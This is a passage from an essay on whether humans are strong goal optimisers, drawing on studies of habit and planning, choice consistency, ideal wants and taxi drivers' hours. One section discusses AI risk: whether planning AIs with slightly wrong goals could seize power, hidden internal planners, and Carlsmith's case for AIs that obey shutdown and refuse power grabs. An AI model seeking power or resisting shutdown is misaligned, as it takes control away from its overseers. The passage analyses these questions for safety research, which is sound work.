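- **Learned values.** Omar's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, builds a model of the world by predicting what he will see and hear, including what people say. He has heard "meat" and "cruel" together so often that they now lie close together in this model, and the bad feeling attached to one has spread to the other.
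- **Habits.** The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, strengthen actions that lead to reward. They learned to steer him to the burger stall at the station long before he changed his mind.
- **Slow planning.** The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, can override the habit and work out where to eat in a strange city.

Millidge thinks the brain has no built-in search procedure, so people have to learn to plan. In his view, the prefrontal cortex learns through reward to think in steps. Planning is slow because the brain does many things at once but is bad at long chains of reasoning, so even a few planned steps take many rounds of thought. Much of what looks like planning may not involve comparing outcomes. For example, a person can ask himself what a vegetarian would do, and his model of the world supplies an answer, much as it would supply the next word of a familiar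 sentence.

His new value can also become rewarding in itself and gradually train new habits, until he walks past the stall without effort. Until then, the three processes favour different actions. Millidge uses this conflict to explain why people act against values they sincerely profess, and why a way of thinking can persist after they abandon the beliefs that justified it.

Parts of this account are standard neuroscience, such as the role of the basal ganglia in learning from reward and of the prefrontal cortex in overriding habits. Three of its claims are much more speculative: that values are positions in a language-like space, that people acquire planning through reward, and that the cortex generates rewards that train it.

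Millidge's account of how habits form may need revising. It assumes a standard reinforcement-learning process, which adjusts an estimate of an action's value whenever the reward differs from the prediction. The psychologist Anne Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from simple learning tasks, covering 594 people. A fast process based on working memory and a slower, habit-like process together explained their behaviour best, and neither works like standard reinforcement learning. This would change the explanation of how people acquire shortcuts, but people would still rely on them.

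### A task that separates habit from planning

Watching Nadia ride over an open bridge doesn't reveal whether she consulted a map or took that route out of habit. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which planning and habit lead to different choices many times an hour.

In each round of this "two-step task", a player first picks one of two symbols. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue one otherwise, while symbol B does the reverse. The player then picks one of two options on that screen, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

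The informative rounds are those with a rare crossing. Say the player picks A, lands unexpectedly on blue, and wins. Someone who simply repeats what paid off will pick A again. Someone with a map of the task will see that blue has become more attractive and that B is the better way to get there. Suppose the player thought that the best option on each screen paid half the time, and now raises the estimate for blue to 0.7. The two symbols are then worth

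- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- B: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

and the planner switches to B. The full pattern is as follows.

| Last round | Model-free player tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual crossing, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare crossing, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual crossing, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare crossing, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Seventeen people played 201 rounds each, and as a group they showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula in which each symbol's value is a weighted average:

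value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value.

The median weight on planning, w, was 0.39, so habit had somewhat more influence than planning. Individuals varied considerably, and the statistical indicator of planning was positive in only 10 of the 17.

Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region within the basal ganglia, reflected both kinds of prediction. Researchers had associated this region with model-free learning alone. Its activity also reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices did so. Daw and colleagues concluded that the two processes are more integrated than the usual picture of separate systems allows. This fits poorly with Millidge's account, which places a habit learner at the base and adds planning on top.

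The figure of 0.39 describes how two calculations combine in one artificial task, not the share of decisions that people plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version of the task gave players little incentive to be model-based, and uses data from a newer version with a larger reward for planning. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that the demands of the environment guide which kind of control people use. A low weight may therefore show that people save effort when planning brings little reward, as a sensible optimiser would.

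### Habit or a muddled map?

Feher da Silva and Hare came to doubt the standard reading by accident, as they describe in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* They were using a similar task to study habits when they found that rewards had negative effects that neither habit nor planning could explain. They decided that the players had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story in which players travelled by magic carpet and the rare crossings had a reason.

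Signs of habit then largely vanished. In an early poster with almost the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported the median weight on planning for players of each version. The odds were the same as in the original task.

| Version | Players | Median weight on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues' original | 17 | 0.39 |
| A later repeat with abstract instructions | 206 | 0.27 |
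| Two versions with a story | 45 in all | 0.76 and 0.79 |

They also simulated players who always plan but have a wrong model of the task. One believes that a certain symbol is unlucky and halves the value of whatever follows it. Another learns much more from usual crossings than from rare ones. The standard analysis classified both as partly habitual, although neither had any habits. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, their published 2020 paper, concludes that well-instructed people show little, if any, simple model-free influence. In the preprint, Feher da Silva and Hare add that many players do misunderstand the task, and that people form too many different models of it for their behaviour to be simply divided between two kinds of learning.

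This is a serious challenge to the 2011 result, but the later evidence is mixed. Another group repeated the magic carpet version with 59 people and again found a blend of habit and planning. Excluding the few players who failed questions about the rules made no real difference, so misunderstanding of the task probably doesn't fully explain the blend.

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach and told participants almost nothing about how the task worked. In their simplified version, 67 healthy volunteers played three sessions of 300 rounds. The volunteers repeated rewarded choices from the start, but by the third session only 10 were detectably planning. The experimenters then explained the structure to 41 of the others, and 21 of them began to plan in the next session, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation. Models of players with the kinds of wrong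 map that Feher da Silva and Hare describe fitted the uninstructed data worse than a model of ordinary habit did.

Even in the first session, players pressed the second key faster after a usual crossing (399 milliseconds) than after a rare one (514 milliseconds). They had begun to anticipate what led where before they used that knowledge in their choices, which suggests how habit and knowledge can coexist.

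These experiments suggest that how much people plan depends heavily on whether they clearly understand how their choices lead to outcomes. People get clear explanations in only some parts of everyday life. A new employee, for example, gets a leaflet about the pension scheme but has to learn from experience what annoys the manager. The experiments also can't show that the well-instructed players worked out the consequences every round. After fifty rounds, someone could follow a learned shortcut such as "if a rare crossing led to a reward, switch", and their choices would look like planning.

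### Looking ahead in board games

In the two-step task, nobody can look more than two steps ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game with more room for skill. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but there are about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

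The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, then explores the most promising continuations and drops poor ones. It also leaves out some patterns at random to mimic lapses of attention. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the model finds, counting both players' moves. The model predicted people's exact move about 41 per cent of the time, and it also helped to predict how long they thought and where they looked.

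Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move overall. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63 per cent against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Players' knowledge of which patterns matter didn't improve, and changes in it lowered ratings by about 7 points. These figures don't quite add up to the total. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games, depth again increased and oversights fell. Their knowledge of patterns improved too, perhaps because they started with less of it.

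Planning depth increased with practice, whereas it should have fallen if expertise consisted only of replacing search with stored responses. The gain seems to depend partly on better perception. The better players were also better at reconstructing the patterns that matter from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that quicker recognition lets a player evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead. In this game, pattern recognition and search seem to support each other. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from one or the other.

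People planned more deeply when given 20 seconds per move instead of 5, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more. The absolute depth estimate of 4 to 6 moves is doubtful because it exceeds what players reported, the later moves in a line are only loosely planned, and the model often keeps searching after its decision is settled. A more realistic stopping rule lowers the estimates, but they still increase with practice.

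People who have never played a game seem to plan too, but not far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented more than 1,000 people with 121 board games, nearly all new to them. A model that looks one step ahead, favouring moves that advance its own goal or block the opponent's, generally captured how first-time players moved.

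The same model could predict how people judge a game before playing it. When 238 people estimated who would win, the model matched their answers best by simulating about six quick games per judgement. It then accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the average estimates, about as much as the noise in the data allows. A version that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65 per cent, and one that moved at random for 47 per cent. Looking one step ahead also takes hundreds of times less computation than the deeper search, so the novices' method looks efficient.

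Beginners therefore pursue the goal of an unfamiliar game from the first move. This is a weak form of direct optimisation, although the games all involved placing pieces on a grid, which most people have done before. Other evidence suggests that people can plan further ahead when they must. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required between one and eight steps of planning. For each kind of problem, their opening moves best matched those of a simulated planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required.

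### Planning as something people copy

In an essay written in January 2023 and published in 2026, Elias Schmied proposed an alternative to both sides' views. He thinks that what looks like long-term planning in humans is a collection of separate behaviours that people pick up from one another. He rejects, for humans, a common view that reflexes generalise into rules of thumb, which then generalise into an all-purpose ability to plan.

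Steven Byrnes describes ordering a cake that will arrive much later as planning with a model of the world. Schmied instead sees a learned association between thinking about food and ordering it in advance, and admits never having considered ordering cake a week ahead despite enjoying it just as much. Similarly, most school-leavers look at universities because that is what people like them do at eighteen. Even the founder, in this view, is playing a high-status role that comes with habits such as working hard and asking for help. Such roles look goal-directed because people copy those who succeed, so behaviours that achieved something spread over thousands of years.

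Schmied gives three arguments against the idea that people have a general planner. First, introspection reveals only simple patterns triggered by the current situation. Second, a theory without a general planner has fewer parts, and it explains why people are so inflexible without adding a list of biases. Third, if a cake arrives a week after it was ordered, it is unclear how the brain would learn that ordering it caused it to arrive.

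The last argument seems weak, because people don't have to discover the connection through reward. A shop assistant can tell them that orders take a week. This is social learning too, as Schmied could answer, but learning a fact from someone is different from copying a plan. A person who knows how long orders take, when the party is and how small the freezer is can combine these facts into a plan that nobody has shown them.

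The same distinction appears in the experiments. Few of Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' volunteers became planners after 900 rounds of experience, but about half of the rest did once another person explained the structure of the task, which supports Schmied. However, the volunteers still had to combine that explanation with the latest wins and losses to decide which option to choose next. The board games are harder for Schmied to explain, because people pursued the goals of games for which their culture had no script, and they learned to plan further ahead in four-in-a-row just by playing against a computer.

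However, a round of the two-step task lasts seconds and a board game lasts minutes. Schmied allows that people have general methods for dealing with their immediate surroundings and limits the claim to plans that reach far into the future, so none of these experiments tests it. A better test would be a new opportunity whose benefits come only after years, such as a change in pension rules, in a place with no custom yet for dealing with it. If people plan, some should take advantage of it before anyone they know has, whereas if they copy, uptake should spread from friend to friend and depend little on how well each person understands the rules.

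Schmied also softens the view, conceding that people can imagine a dream job and work backwards to the steps that lead there, and so build some form of general planning out of what they learn from others. This softer version is close to Millidge's account, with more emphasis on copying and less on reward. Neither version of Schmied's view implies much about how strongly people optimise, since a founder who learned the role from other founders may still work eighty hours a week and find a way around every obstacle.

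### If the grandmaster wins anyway

Max H asked why any of this matters if the hedge fund trader beats the market or the grandmaster wins the game. It doesn't matter for measuring optimisation power, because the calculation doesn't include how the agent chose. While the bridge is open, Nadia gets to work in 12 minutes whether she searches for a route or remembers one. A grandmaster who wins by recognising patterns steers the game as effectively as one who wins by calculating. So Max H is right that relying on learned shortcuts doesn't make a person a weak optimiser in the domain where they learned them.

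Max H's question leaves open what happens when the domain changes. Suppose two traders have made equal profits in each of ten years of falling interest rates. One has learned which situations usually come before a rise in prices. The other works out each time how rates affect what companies can borrow. If rates start to climb, the first trader's patterns may fail all at once, while the second can apply the same reasoning to the new rates. A client couldn't tell from their past profits which trader is which.

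Planning isn't always safer than habit in a crisis. The second trader's reasoning may leave out something that never mattered while rates were falling, such as a bank that can no longer pay its debts. The planners that Feher da Silva and Hare simulated had the same problem, because they consistently followed a mistaken model of their task. People who rely on habit tend to keep doing what used to work even when it no longer serves their goal, while people who plan tend to keep pursuing the goal even when they misunderstand how to reach it.

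According to Millidge's summary of the research, people act almost entirely on learned responses when a task is familiar, or when they are distracted or overloaded, but can plan when a task is new and difficult and they have the energy. Millidge writes that people can apply a lot of direct optimisation when they really want something. This concedes a lot to Max H, since deciding whether to leave a job and start a company is new, difficult and important to the person deciding. A founder may act on habit for most of the week and still have planned the few choices that determined the company's direction.

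### What each side infers about AI

Millidge infers that AI systems built mainly on amortised optimisation are probably safer. Given enough computing power, a direct optimiser can act in ways it never has before, so its designers have to get its goal right. An amortised system should stay closer to the behaviour it learned. Designers can influence it through its training examples as well as its rewards, and might give it a fuzzy but adequate sense of human values. The main risk is then misgeneralisation, where the system applies what it learned to a new situation in a harmful way.

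Millidge notes that this reasoning might fail if training produces a search process inside the learned rule, since searching is sometimes the best way to get the right answer. Millidge thought this would be difficult for the language models of the time, which compute each word in a fixed number of steps, but noted that they might search across many words, especially if they could write notes to themselves. Asking a model to reason step by step already produced a basic form of planning. Schmied's 2026 note describes current models as breaking complicated coding tasks into parts and thinking of new options to try. Millidge's reassurance therefore applies less well to current models than to the earlier ones.

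Max H found almost no reassurance in the architecture, because a system that reaches roughly human level with the wrong goal seemed deadly whether it used learned responses or search. Resembling the brain also doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour, since a supervillain's brain has much the same structure as anyone else's. Engineers can also add things to an AI system that no brain has, such as a separate search program or many copies working in parallel. Millidge still expected near-term systems to look fairly human, with learned habits and some planning built around a model of the world. Both agreed that this was a central disagreement between them.

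Schmied infers that planning is unlikely to appear in an AI system unless the training data contain it or the training rewards it. If planning is a behaviour, trainers can see it and correct it directly, which makes a hidden planner with its own goals less likely. But this depends on the planning staying visible, and on trainers rewarding good plans instead of merely successful ones. Rewarding success can also lead a system to plans that no human has demonstrated.

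A 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives and that powerful AIs with such drives will be catastrophic. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He agrees that if an AI cares about the long-term future and its values are even slightly wrong, pursuing them to the extreme could leave a world with almost nothing that humans value. But he argues that AI developers don't have to build systems whose motives are fit to be "optimized extremely hard", and can aim instead for systems that follow instructions safely.

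Carlsmith wants those systems to have motives that apply to actions instead of outcomes. An honest person in this sense refuses to lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies next week, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies. Likewise, a safe AI would follow an instruction to shut down even though it could then follow no more instructions. Strange motives are more tolerable here because they only have to make the AI refuse to seize power whenever it has a real chance to do so. An AI with some ambition may still refuse if its aversion to the available methods, or to the risk of failure, is stronger.

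Carlsmith admits that some useful AIs will have to pursue long-term results when instructed, and that their aims will then conflict with their restraints. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. The more such ways there are, the less each prohibition helps, so Carlsmith also wants developers to limit what an AI can do. The effects of strange motives in new situations are hard to predict. Carlsmith calls relying on such motives in AIs smarter than humans extremely dangerous, though less hopeless than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

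This proposal doesn't depend on how much an AI plans. A system that searches far ahead could still refuse certain actions, and one that runs on learned responses could have learned terrible responses. The same is true of people. A barrister may spend months planning how to win a case, anticipate every argument from the other side, and never consider bribing a juror. Her refusal makes some victories impossible, so a pure maximiser of cases won would count it as a handicap. Within that limit, though, she can optimise as hard as anyone.

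## How consistently ordinary people pursue their goals

Outside laboratory games and courtrooms, where somebody else sets the goal and most of the rules, people have to work out for themselves what they want and how to get it. Anna Salamon argued in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) that people mostly don't do this. She later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that runs workshops on clearer thinking.

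### The steps people skip

Salamon was answering another forum member's puzzle about a man whose only wish is to become the best comedian ever, and who prepares by watching re-runs of an old Garfield cartoon. She grants that people like him have goals in a limited sense. They tell stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that suit the role, and are sometimes glad or disappointed at the result. But she lists eight things that they don't do automatically:

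1. Ask what they are trying to achieve.
2. Ask how they could tell if they had achieved it, and how to track their progress.
3. Become strongly curious about anything that would help.
4. Gather that information, for example by asking how other people usually reach the goal.
5. Test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and record which work.
6. Put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best.
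7. Make sure that they really want the goal, and settle their doubts in advance.
8. Arrange their surroundings and company so that they keep going through frustration and temptation.

Instead, people act from habit or impulse, or they remember the goal and do something that feels connected with it. The man watches the cartoon because it is connected with comedy.

Salamon explains this by comparing it to a calculus test. An eight-year-old would fail the test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, so fear of success isn't needed to explain the failure. Similarly, most courses of action do very little for any given goal, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that do a lot. Understanding the eight steps doesn't help much, because conscious reasoning has little influence on the motives that drive behaviour. Someone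 can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still not want to step on it. One commenter complained that few replies to her essay proposed any solutions, which gives her view some support because those readers had the list of steps available.

She offers no data, and she is guessing when she estimates that perhaps 5 per cent of people could see the use of these steps once someone pointed them out. Her examples are more persuasive. People train for years "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. Others type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing course. Suppose one of them types for two hours a day, and twenty hours of practice would double their speed. They would then save an hour a day and recover the time spent practising in twenty working days.

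This is mainly a claim about optimisation power. Salamon compares people with what they could achieve after a little deliberate searching, which is a much higher standard than random behaviour or an average day. The fifth and sixth steps also concern persistence, because a persistent person drops methods that have stopped working. The would-be comedian could watch cartoons faithfully for ten years and still not be persistent in this sense.

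Salamon claims that people don't systematically choose the actions that would be best for their claimed goals "or for any other goals". This rules out the obvious reply that the man really wants to watch cartoons and does so very successfully. Economists can test something close to her claim, and psychologists have tested her remark that people mostly act from habit.

### How much of a day is habit

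Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students at Texas A&M University a watch that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and what they were thinking about. In the first study, 70 students kept the diary for a day and recorded one activity per chime. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and recorded everything they were doing at each chime. Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it nearly every day and usually in the same place.

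By this definition, 35 per cent of activities in the first study were habits, and 43 per cent in the second. Wood and colleagues had expected the second figure to be higher, because someone who can list only one activity tends to choose the one that needs attention. *Habits: a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) puts the figure at about 45 per cent across studies of students and other adults. The share varied widely by activity. In the second study, whose participants were students, habits made up 88 per cent of washing and dressing, 54 per cent of entertainment, 32 per cent of schoolwork and 21 per cent of cleaning.

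Students were also more likely to be thinking about something unrelated when they acted from habit. In the first study, they did so during 60 per cent of their habits and 29 per cent of their other activities. The gap was smaller in the second study, at 51 and 36 per cent. Habits tend to be easy, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared when Wood and colleagues looked only at driving and watching television. The students did these two activities about as often from habit as not.

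The students rated their habits as less important to their personal goals than their other activities, by 0.7 points on a five-point scale. This seems to support Millidge's view that people act out of habit and pursue little, though people may underrate what a habit does for them. Hardly any student would describe brushing their teeth as pursuing a personal goal, but it may affect their life at sixty more than many things they think hard about. The diaries also provide little evidence about persistence, because nobody recorded what the students did when something got in their way.

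### Habits and intentions

Counting repeated activities doesn't show whether people meant to do them. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) sent 105 adults in Britain and Australia six messages a day for a week. At each message, participants reported what they were doing, whether they had started it automatically, whether they were carrying it out automatically, and whether they had intended to do it.

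People started 65 per cent of their activities out of habit, carried out 88 per cent at least partly out of habit, and intended 76 per cent. The 88 per cent figure made headlines but isn't very informative. As the news site Silicon Canals points out in its report on the study, it would include even jogging along a new route while watching for the next turning, because the jogger's legs move automatically. How often habit starts an activity is a better guide to whether people choose what they do. The table combines this with intention, using figures from the same report.

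| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 17% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | about 7% |

The last figure is the remainder, and the first row adds up to slightly less than 65 per cent, perhaps because of how the researchers averaged. People were only slightly less likely to be doing what they intended when they acted from habit. They intended a little over seven in ten of the activities they started out of habit, compared with a little over eight in ten of the others. In about a sixth of the moments, habit openly conflicted with intention, and people found themselves doing something they had never intended.

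The likely reason, according to CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals*, is that people usually form habits by repeating something they intended. Such a habit can serve the goal better than deciding each time. Suppose Joan needs to take a blood pressure tablet every morning. If she decides afresh each day and remembers 95 per cent of the time, she misses about 18 tablets a year. If she keeps the tablets next to the kettle and takes one out of habit 99 per cent of the time, she misses about 4. She thought about the goal only once, when she moved the tablets (the last of Salamon's eight steps), so an observer who saw only her daily routine would find no sign of planning.

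Habit can prompt people to exercise, but they still have to concentrate while doing it. Rebar and colleagues found that people were more likely to start exercising out of habit than to start other activities that way, but less likely to carry out exercise automatically.

The figure for intention is probably too high. The question was whether the person had "a plan or a goal", and someone might say yes because of a general resolution made years ago. The participants were volunteers, who tend to be unusually conscientious. People also misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* describes an experiment with 809 adults on helping and a diary study of coffee drinking among 112 American students. In both, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as moods and other inner states did, but people mostly explained their behaviour by the inner states. Some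 of the intentions reported in the week-long study may therefore be explanations people came up with afterwards.

Even accurate figures would reveal little about how much of a person's life a single goal guides. Someone who means to watch one episode and does has carried out an intention, but it guided less than an hour of their life. Rebar and colleagues' headline figures treat each moment separately, so they can't show whether a person's intentions on Tuesday and Friday served the same goal.

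### Do people's choices fit any goal at all?

Economists can test whether people choose consistently without asking them what they want. If a person's choices maximise some utility function, they can't contradict one another in certain ways, so an observer can look for those contradictions. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands.

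Each person completed 25 rounds online. In each round, they divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one of the accounts, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The rate at which people could exchange blue points for red changed from round to round. At the end, the computer chose one round and paid the person a quarter of a euro for each point they had earned in it.

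Suppose that a player called Eva makes these two choices.

| Round | If she puts everything in blue | If she puts everything in red | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 points | 50 points | 20 blue and 40 red |
| 2 | 50 points | 100 points | 40 blue and 20 red |

In round 1, she chose 20 blue and 40 red points. The mix she chose later, 40 blue and 20 red, would have used 40/100 of her budget for the blue points and 20/50 for the red, or 80 per cent in all, so she seems to prefer 20 blue and 40 red. In round 2, she chose 40 blue and 20 red, even though 20 blue and 40 red would have cost only 80 per cent of her budget. Each mix therefore ranks above the other, and no utility function that gives more points a higher value can produce both choices.

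The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of consistency that measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the fraction to which all the budgets must be shrunk for the contradictions to disappear. If Eva's budgets were just under 80 per cent of their real size, she couldn't have afforded the mix she rejected in either round, and her choices would no longer conflict. Her score is therefore 0.80, which means roughly that inconsistency wasted up to a fifth of her budget. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. Over 25 choices, a person can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the index covers these longer cycles too.

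The Dutch players averaged 0.881. Choi and colleagues report in their appendix that 23 per cent of the players never contradicted themselves and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold one economist had suggested for counting someone as a utility maximiser. Simulated players who chose at random averaged 0.659, and only about 5 per cent of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real players. In this task, most people behaved much more as if they had some goal than as if they had none.

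However, the task displayed every option on a single line. Most of Salamon's steps involve finding options and learning what they lead to, and the Dutch players didn't need to do either. Someone could score a perfect 1 and still choose a career without comparing salaries. Her stronger claim looks wrong for choices people can see in front of them, but the experiment didn't test it for choices they would have to look for.

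### Why consistent choice need not be strong optimisation

A player who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, also scores 1, because her choices fit a utility function in which only blue points matter. But in Eva's second round, this player would have an even chance of 50 points when the other account offered an even chance of 100, so she would give up half her expected earnings. Of the 1,182 players, 29 did something like this almost every time.

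Choi and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter score. They added a mirror image of each of a player's 25 choices, with the colours swapped, because the swap shouldn't matter to anyone who only wants money. The player who always chooses blue is very inconsistent by this score. The average across all players fell from 0.881 to 0.733, so much of the consistency in the first score came from choices that followed a pattern but weren't good ones.

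Another player might always put the same number of points in both accounts. This rule suits someone who hates risk, and it scores 1 for consistency with almost no thought. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may score highly because they adopt a simple rule to deal with a complicated problem, in which case their choices may not reflect their real preferences. Outside the laboratory, someone who spends every free evening on the sofa, whatever else they could do, is also almost perfectly consistent.

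Low consistency doesn't prove weak pursuit either. A player whose hand slips, or who changes her mind about risk halfway through, scores lower no matter how hard she tries. The index tests whether a single ranking could explain somebody's choices, and almost any ranking will do. It doesn't measure power, persistence or scope.

The link between consistency and wealth is more relevant to scope. Choi and colleagues found that households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person mainly responsible for their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. The main estimate, from 517 households, hardly changed when they also allowed for that person's conscientiousness or attitude to risk, or, in smaller samples, for past income or the person's own estimate of their chance of reaching eighty. Households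 in which this person was more consistent were also more likely to own their home, and Dutch tax rules favour home ownership.

Wealth depends on thousands of decisions made over decades, so its link with the index is some evidence that people who divide points on a screen in an orderly way also choose that way in many other parts of their lives. But this is only a correlation in a fairly small sample, and perhaps people who take care over a survey also take care over their savings. The case is also a little weaker because the stricter score, which is higher for people who go after the money sensibly, didn't help predict wealth once Choi and colleagues had included the first one. They suggest that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability. And some people don't want to be rich, so their wealth is little evidence of how well they pursue what they do want.

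### How much people would want if they could have anything

An agent that always prefers more has a reason to keep optimising. Economists often assume that people always want more, at least of money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this assumption in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life.

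In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022), an article carried by the newspaper BusinessMirror, the researchers explain that they asked people to choose a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before. The researchers made the money a matter of luck because they worried that people would otherwise think of the long hours, risky investments or crimes it might take to get a large sum, and name a small one for that reason.

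In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought that $10 million or less would be enough for their ideal life, and in some countries most people said $1 million or less would be enough. Between 8 and 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Their share of the population wasn't systematically higher or lower in richer countries.

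So most people say they don't want to maximise money. This is mainly evidence about the scope of their goals. Someone who wanted to end malaria, or to steer the distant future as Max H hopes to, could use far more than $10 million and would have good reason to take the top prize. Few people seem to have had such a goal in mind. But the question was about their own ideal life, so some may not have considered what they could do for others.

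The answers show little about power or persistence. A limited goal can still be very hard to reach, since few people will ever have $1 million, let alone $10 million. Picking the $100 billion prize in a survey takes no effort, whereas someone who wants exactly $1 million may work towards it for forty years. A survey also cannot show whether people would still find $10 million enough once they had it.

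Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, asked a similar question about things that money can't easily buy. More than 8,000 people in 27 countries named their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life if they could have as much as they liked. On average, they wanted only about three quarters of the maximum for qualities such as happiness and health. People in cultures influenced by traditions that emphasise balance and change, such as Buddhism and Confucianism, tended to choose more moderate levels than people in other cultures.

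A scale from no happiness to maximum happiness is hard to interpret, because someone may think that 75 per cent is best and that the maximum would be a kind of mania. The question about lifespan is clearer. The median answer was 90 years, and it rose only to 120 when people imagined a pill that would keep them young for ever. Perhaps they chose numbers close to the lifespans they know, and might ask for another decade at 119. Taken at face value, though, the answers mean that most people don't want even their own enjoyment of life to continue without limit, which makes them very unlike the artificial agents that Soares imagines.

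As with money, a moderate ideal isn't necessarily easy to reach. The median person wanted an IQ of about 130, a level about one person in 44 reaches. Achieving that would be an outcome of about 5.5 bits relative to the general population.

### Taxi drivers on good days and bad days

People can name an ideal without giving anything up, so it is useful to look at people who lose money if they stop work too soon. New York taxi drivers typically paid a fixed fee to use a cab for a shift, kept the fares, and decided when to go home. Their hourly earnings varied with the weather, conventions and subway breakdowns. A busy morning tended to be followed by a busy afternoon, but it was a poor guide to how busy the next day would be.

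A driver who wants to earn the most money in a given number of hours should therefore work longer on good days and go home early on bad ones. Suppose a good day pays $30 an hour, a bad day pays $20, and the driver has 20 hours to divide between one good day and one bad day.

| Plan | Hours on the good day | Hours on the bad day | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after earning $240 each day | 8 | 12 | $480 |
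| Work the same hours each day | 10 | 10 | $500 |
| Work longer on the good day | 12 | 8 | $520 |

Economists summarise such behaviour with an elasticity, the percentage by which hours change when hourly earnings rise by 1 per cent. It is negative for drivers who work less on days when hourly earnings are high, and positive for drivers who work more on those days. A driver who always stops after earning the same daily sum has an elasticity of −1.

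Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, used three sets of drivers' records to estimate the wage elasticity of hours worked. It was clearly negative in two of them, meaning that drivers worked fewer hours when hourly earnings were higher, and it averaged about −1 for inexperienced drivers. The researchers concluded that drivers, or at least new ones, think one day at a time and go home once they reach a loose income target.

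A target like this is a satisficer's aspiration level, and in the table it costs the driver $40 compared with the best plan, which is a loss of optimisation power. The goal is also narrow in scope, because the driver tries to earn enough today, when earning enough this month would need less work. But the target makes the driver more persistent on bad days. When passengers are scarce, a driver with a target is still looking for fares in the twelfth hour, although the best plan is to go home after eight hours.

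Henry Farber disputed the finding in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), using records of every trip in every New York cab from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have seen the increase coming. The elasticity varied a lot between drivers but was rarely far below zero. New drivers with low elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed soon learned to work longer on good days. Farber had much more data, so his picture of the average driver is probably more reliable. His results also fit the earlier result for new drivers fairly well, if some of them start with a daily target and then either drop it or quit.

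Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, looked at when in the shift the money was earned and found that drivers still had an earnings target. Drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, but mainly if the extra money had come recently. An unexpectedly good fare in the first hour makes little difference to when a driver goes home, while the same fare in the eighth hour makes an early finish more likely. Thakral and Tô explain this by a target that adjusts to earnings after a delay. A driver who earns extra early in the shift comes to expect more and keeps working, while one who earns it late feels ahead and stops.

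Such a driver responds to good days much as a maximiser would, but for a different reason, and still makes small mistakes late in the shift. Some of these may not be mistakes, since carrying one passenger after another is more tiring than waiting at a rank. On this evidence, experienced drivers seem to optimise quite well for money within a week's work, and to keep revising their goal during the day.

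### Strong optimisation for ordinary ends

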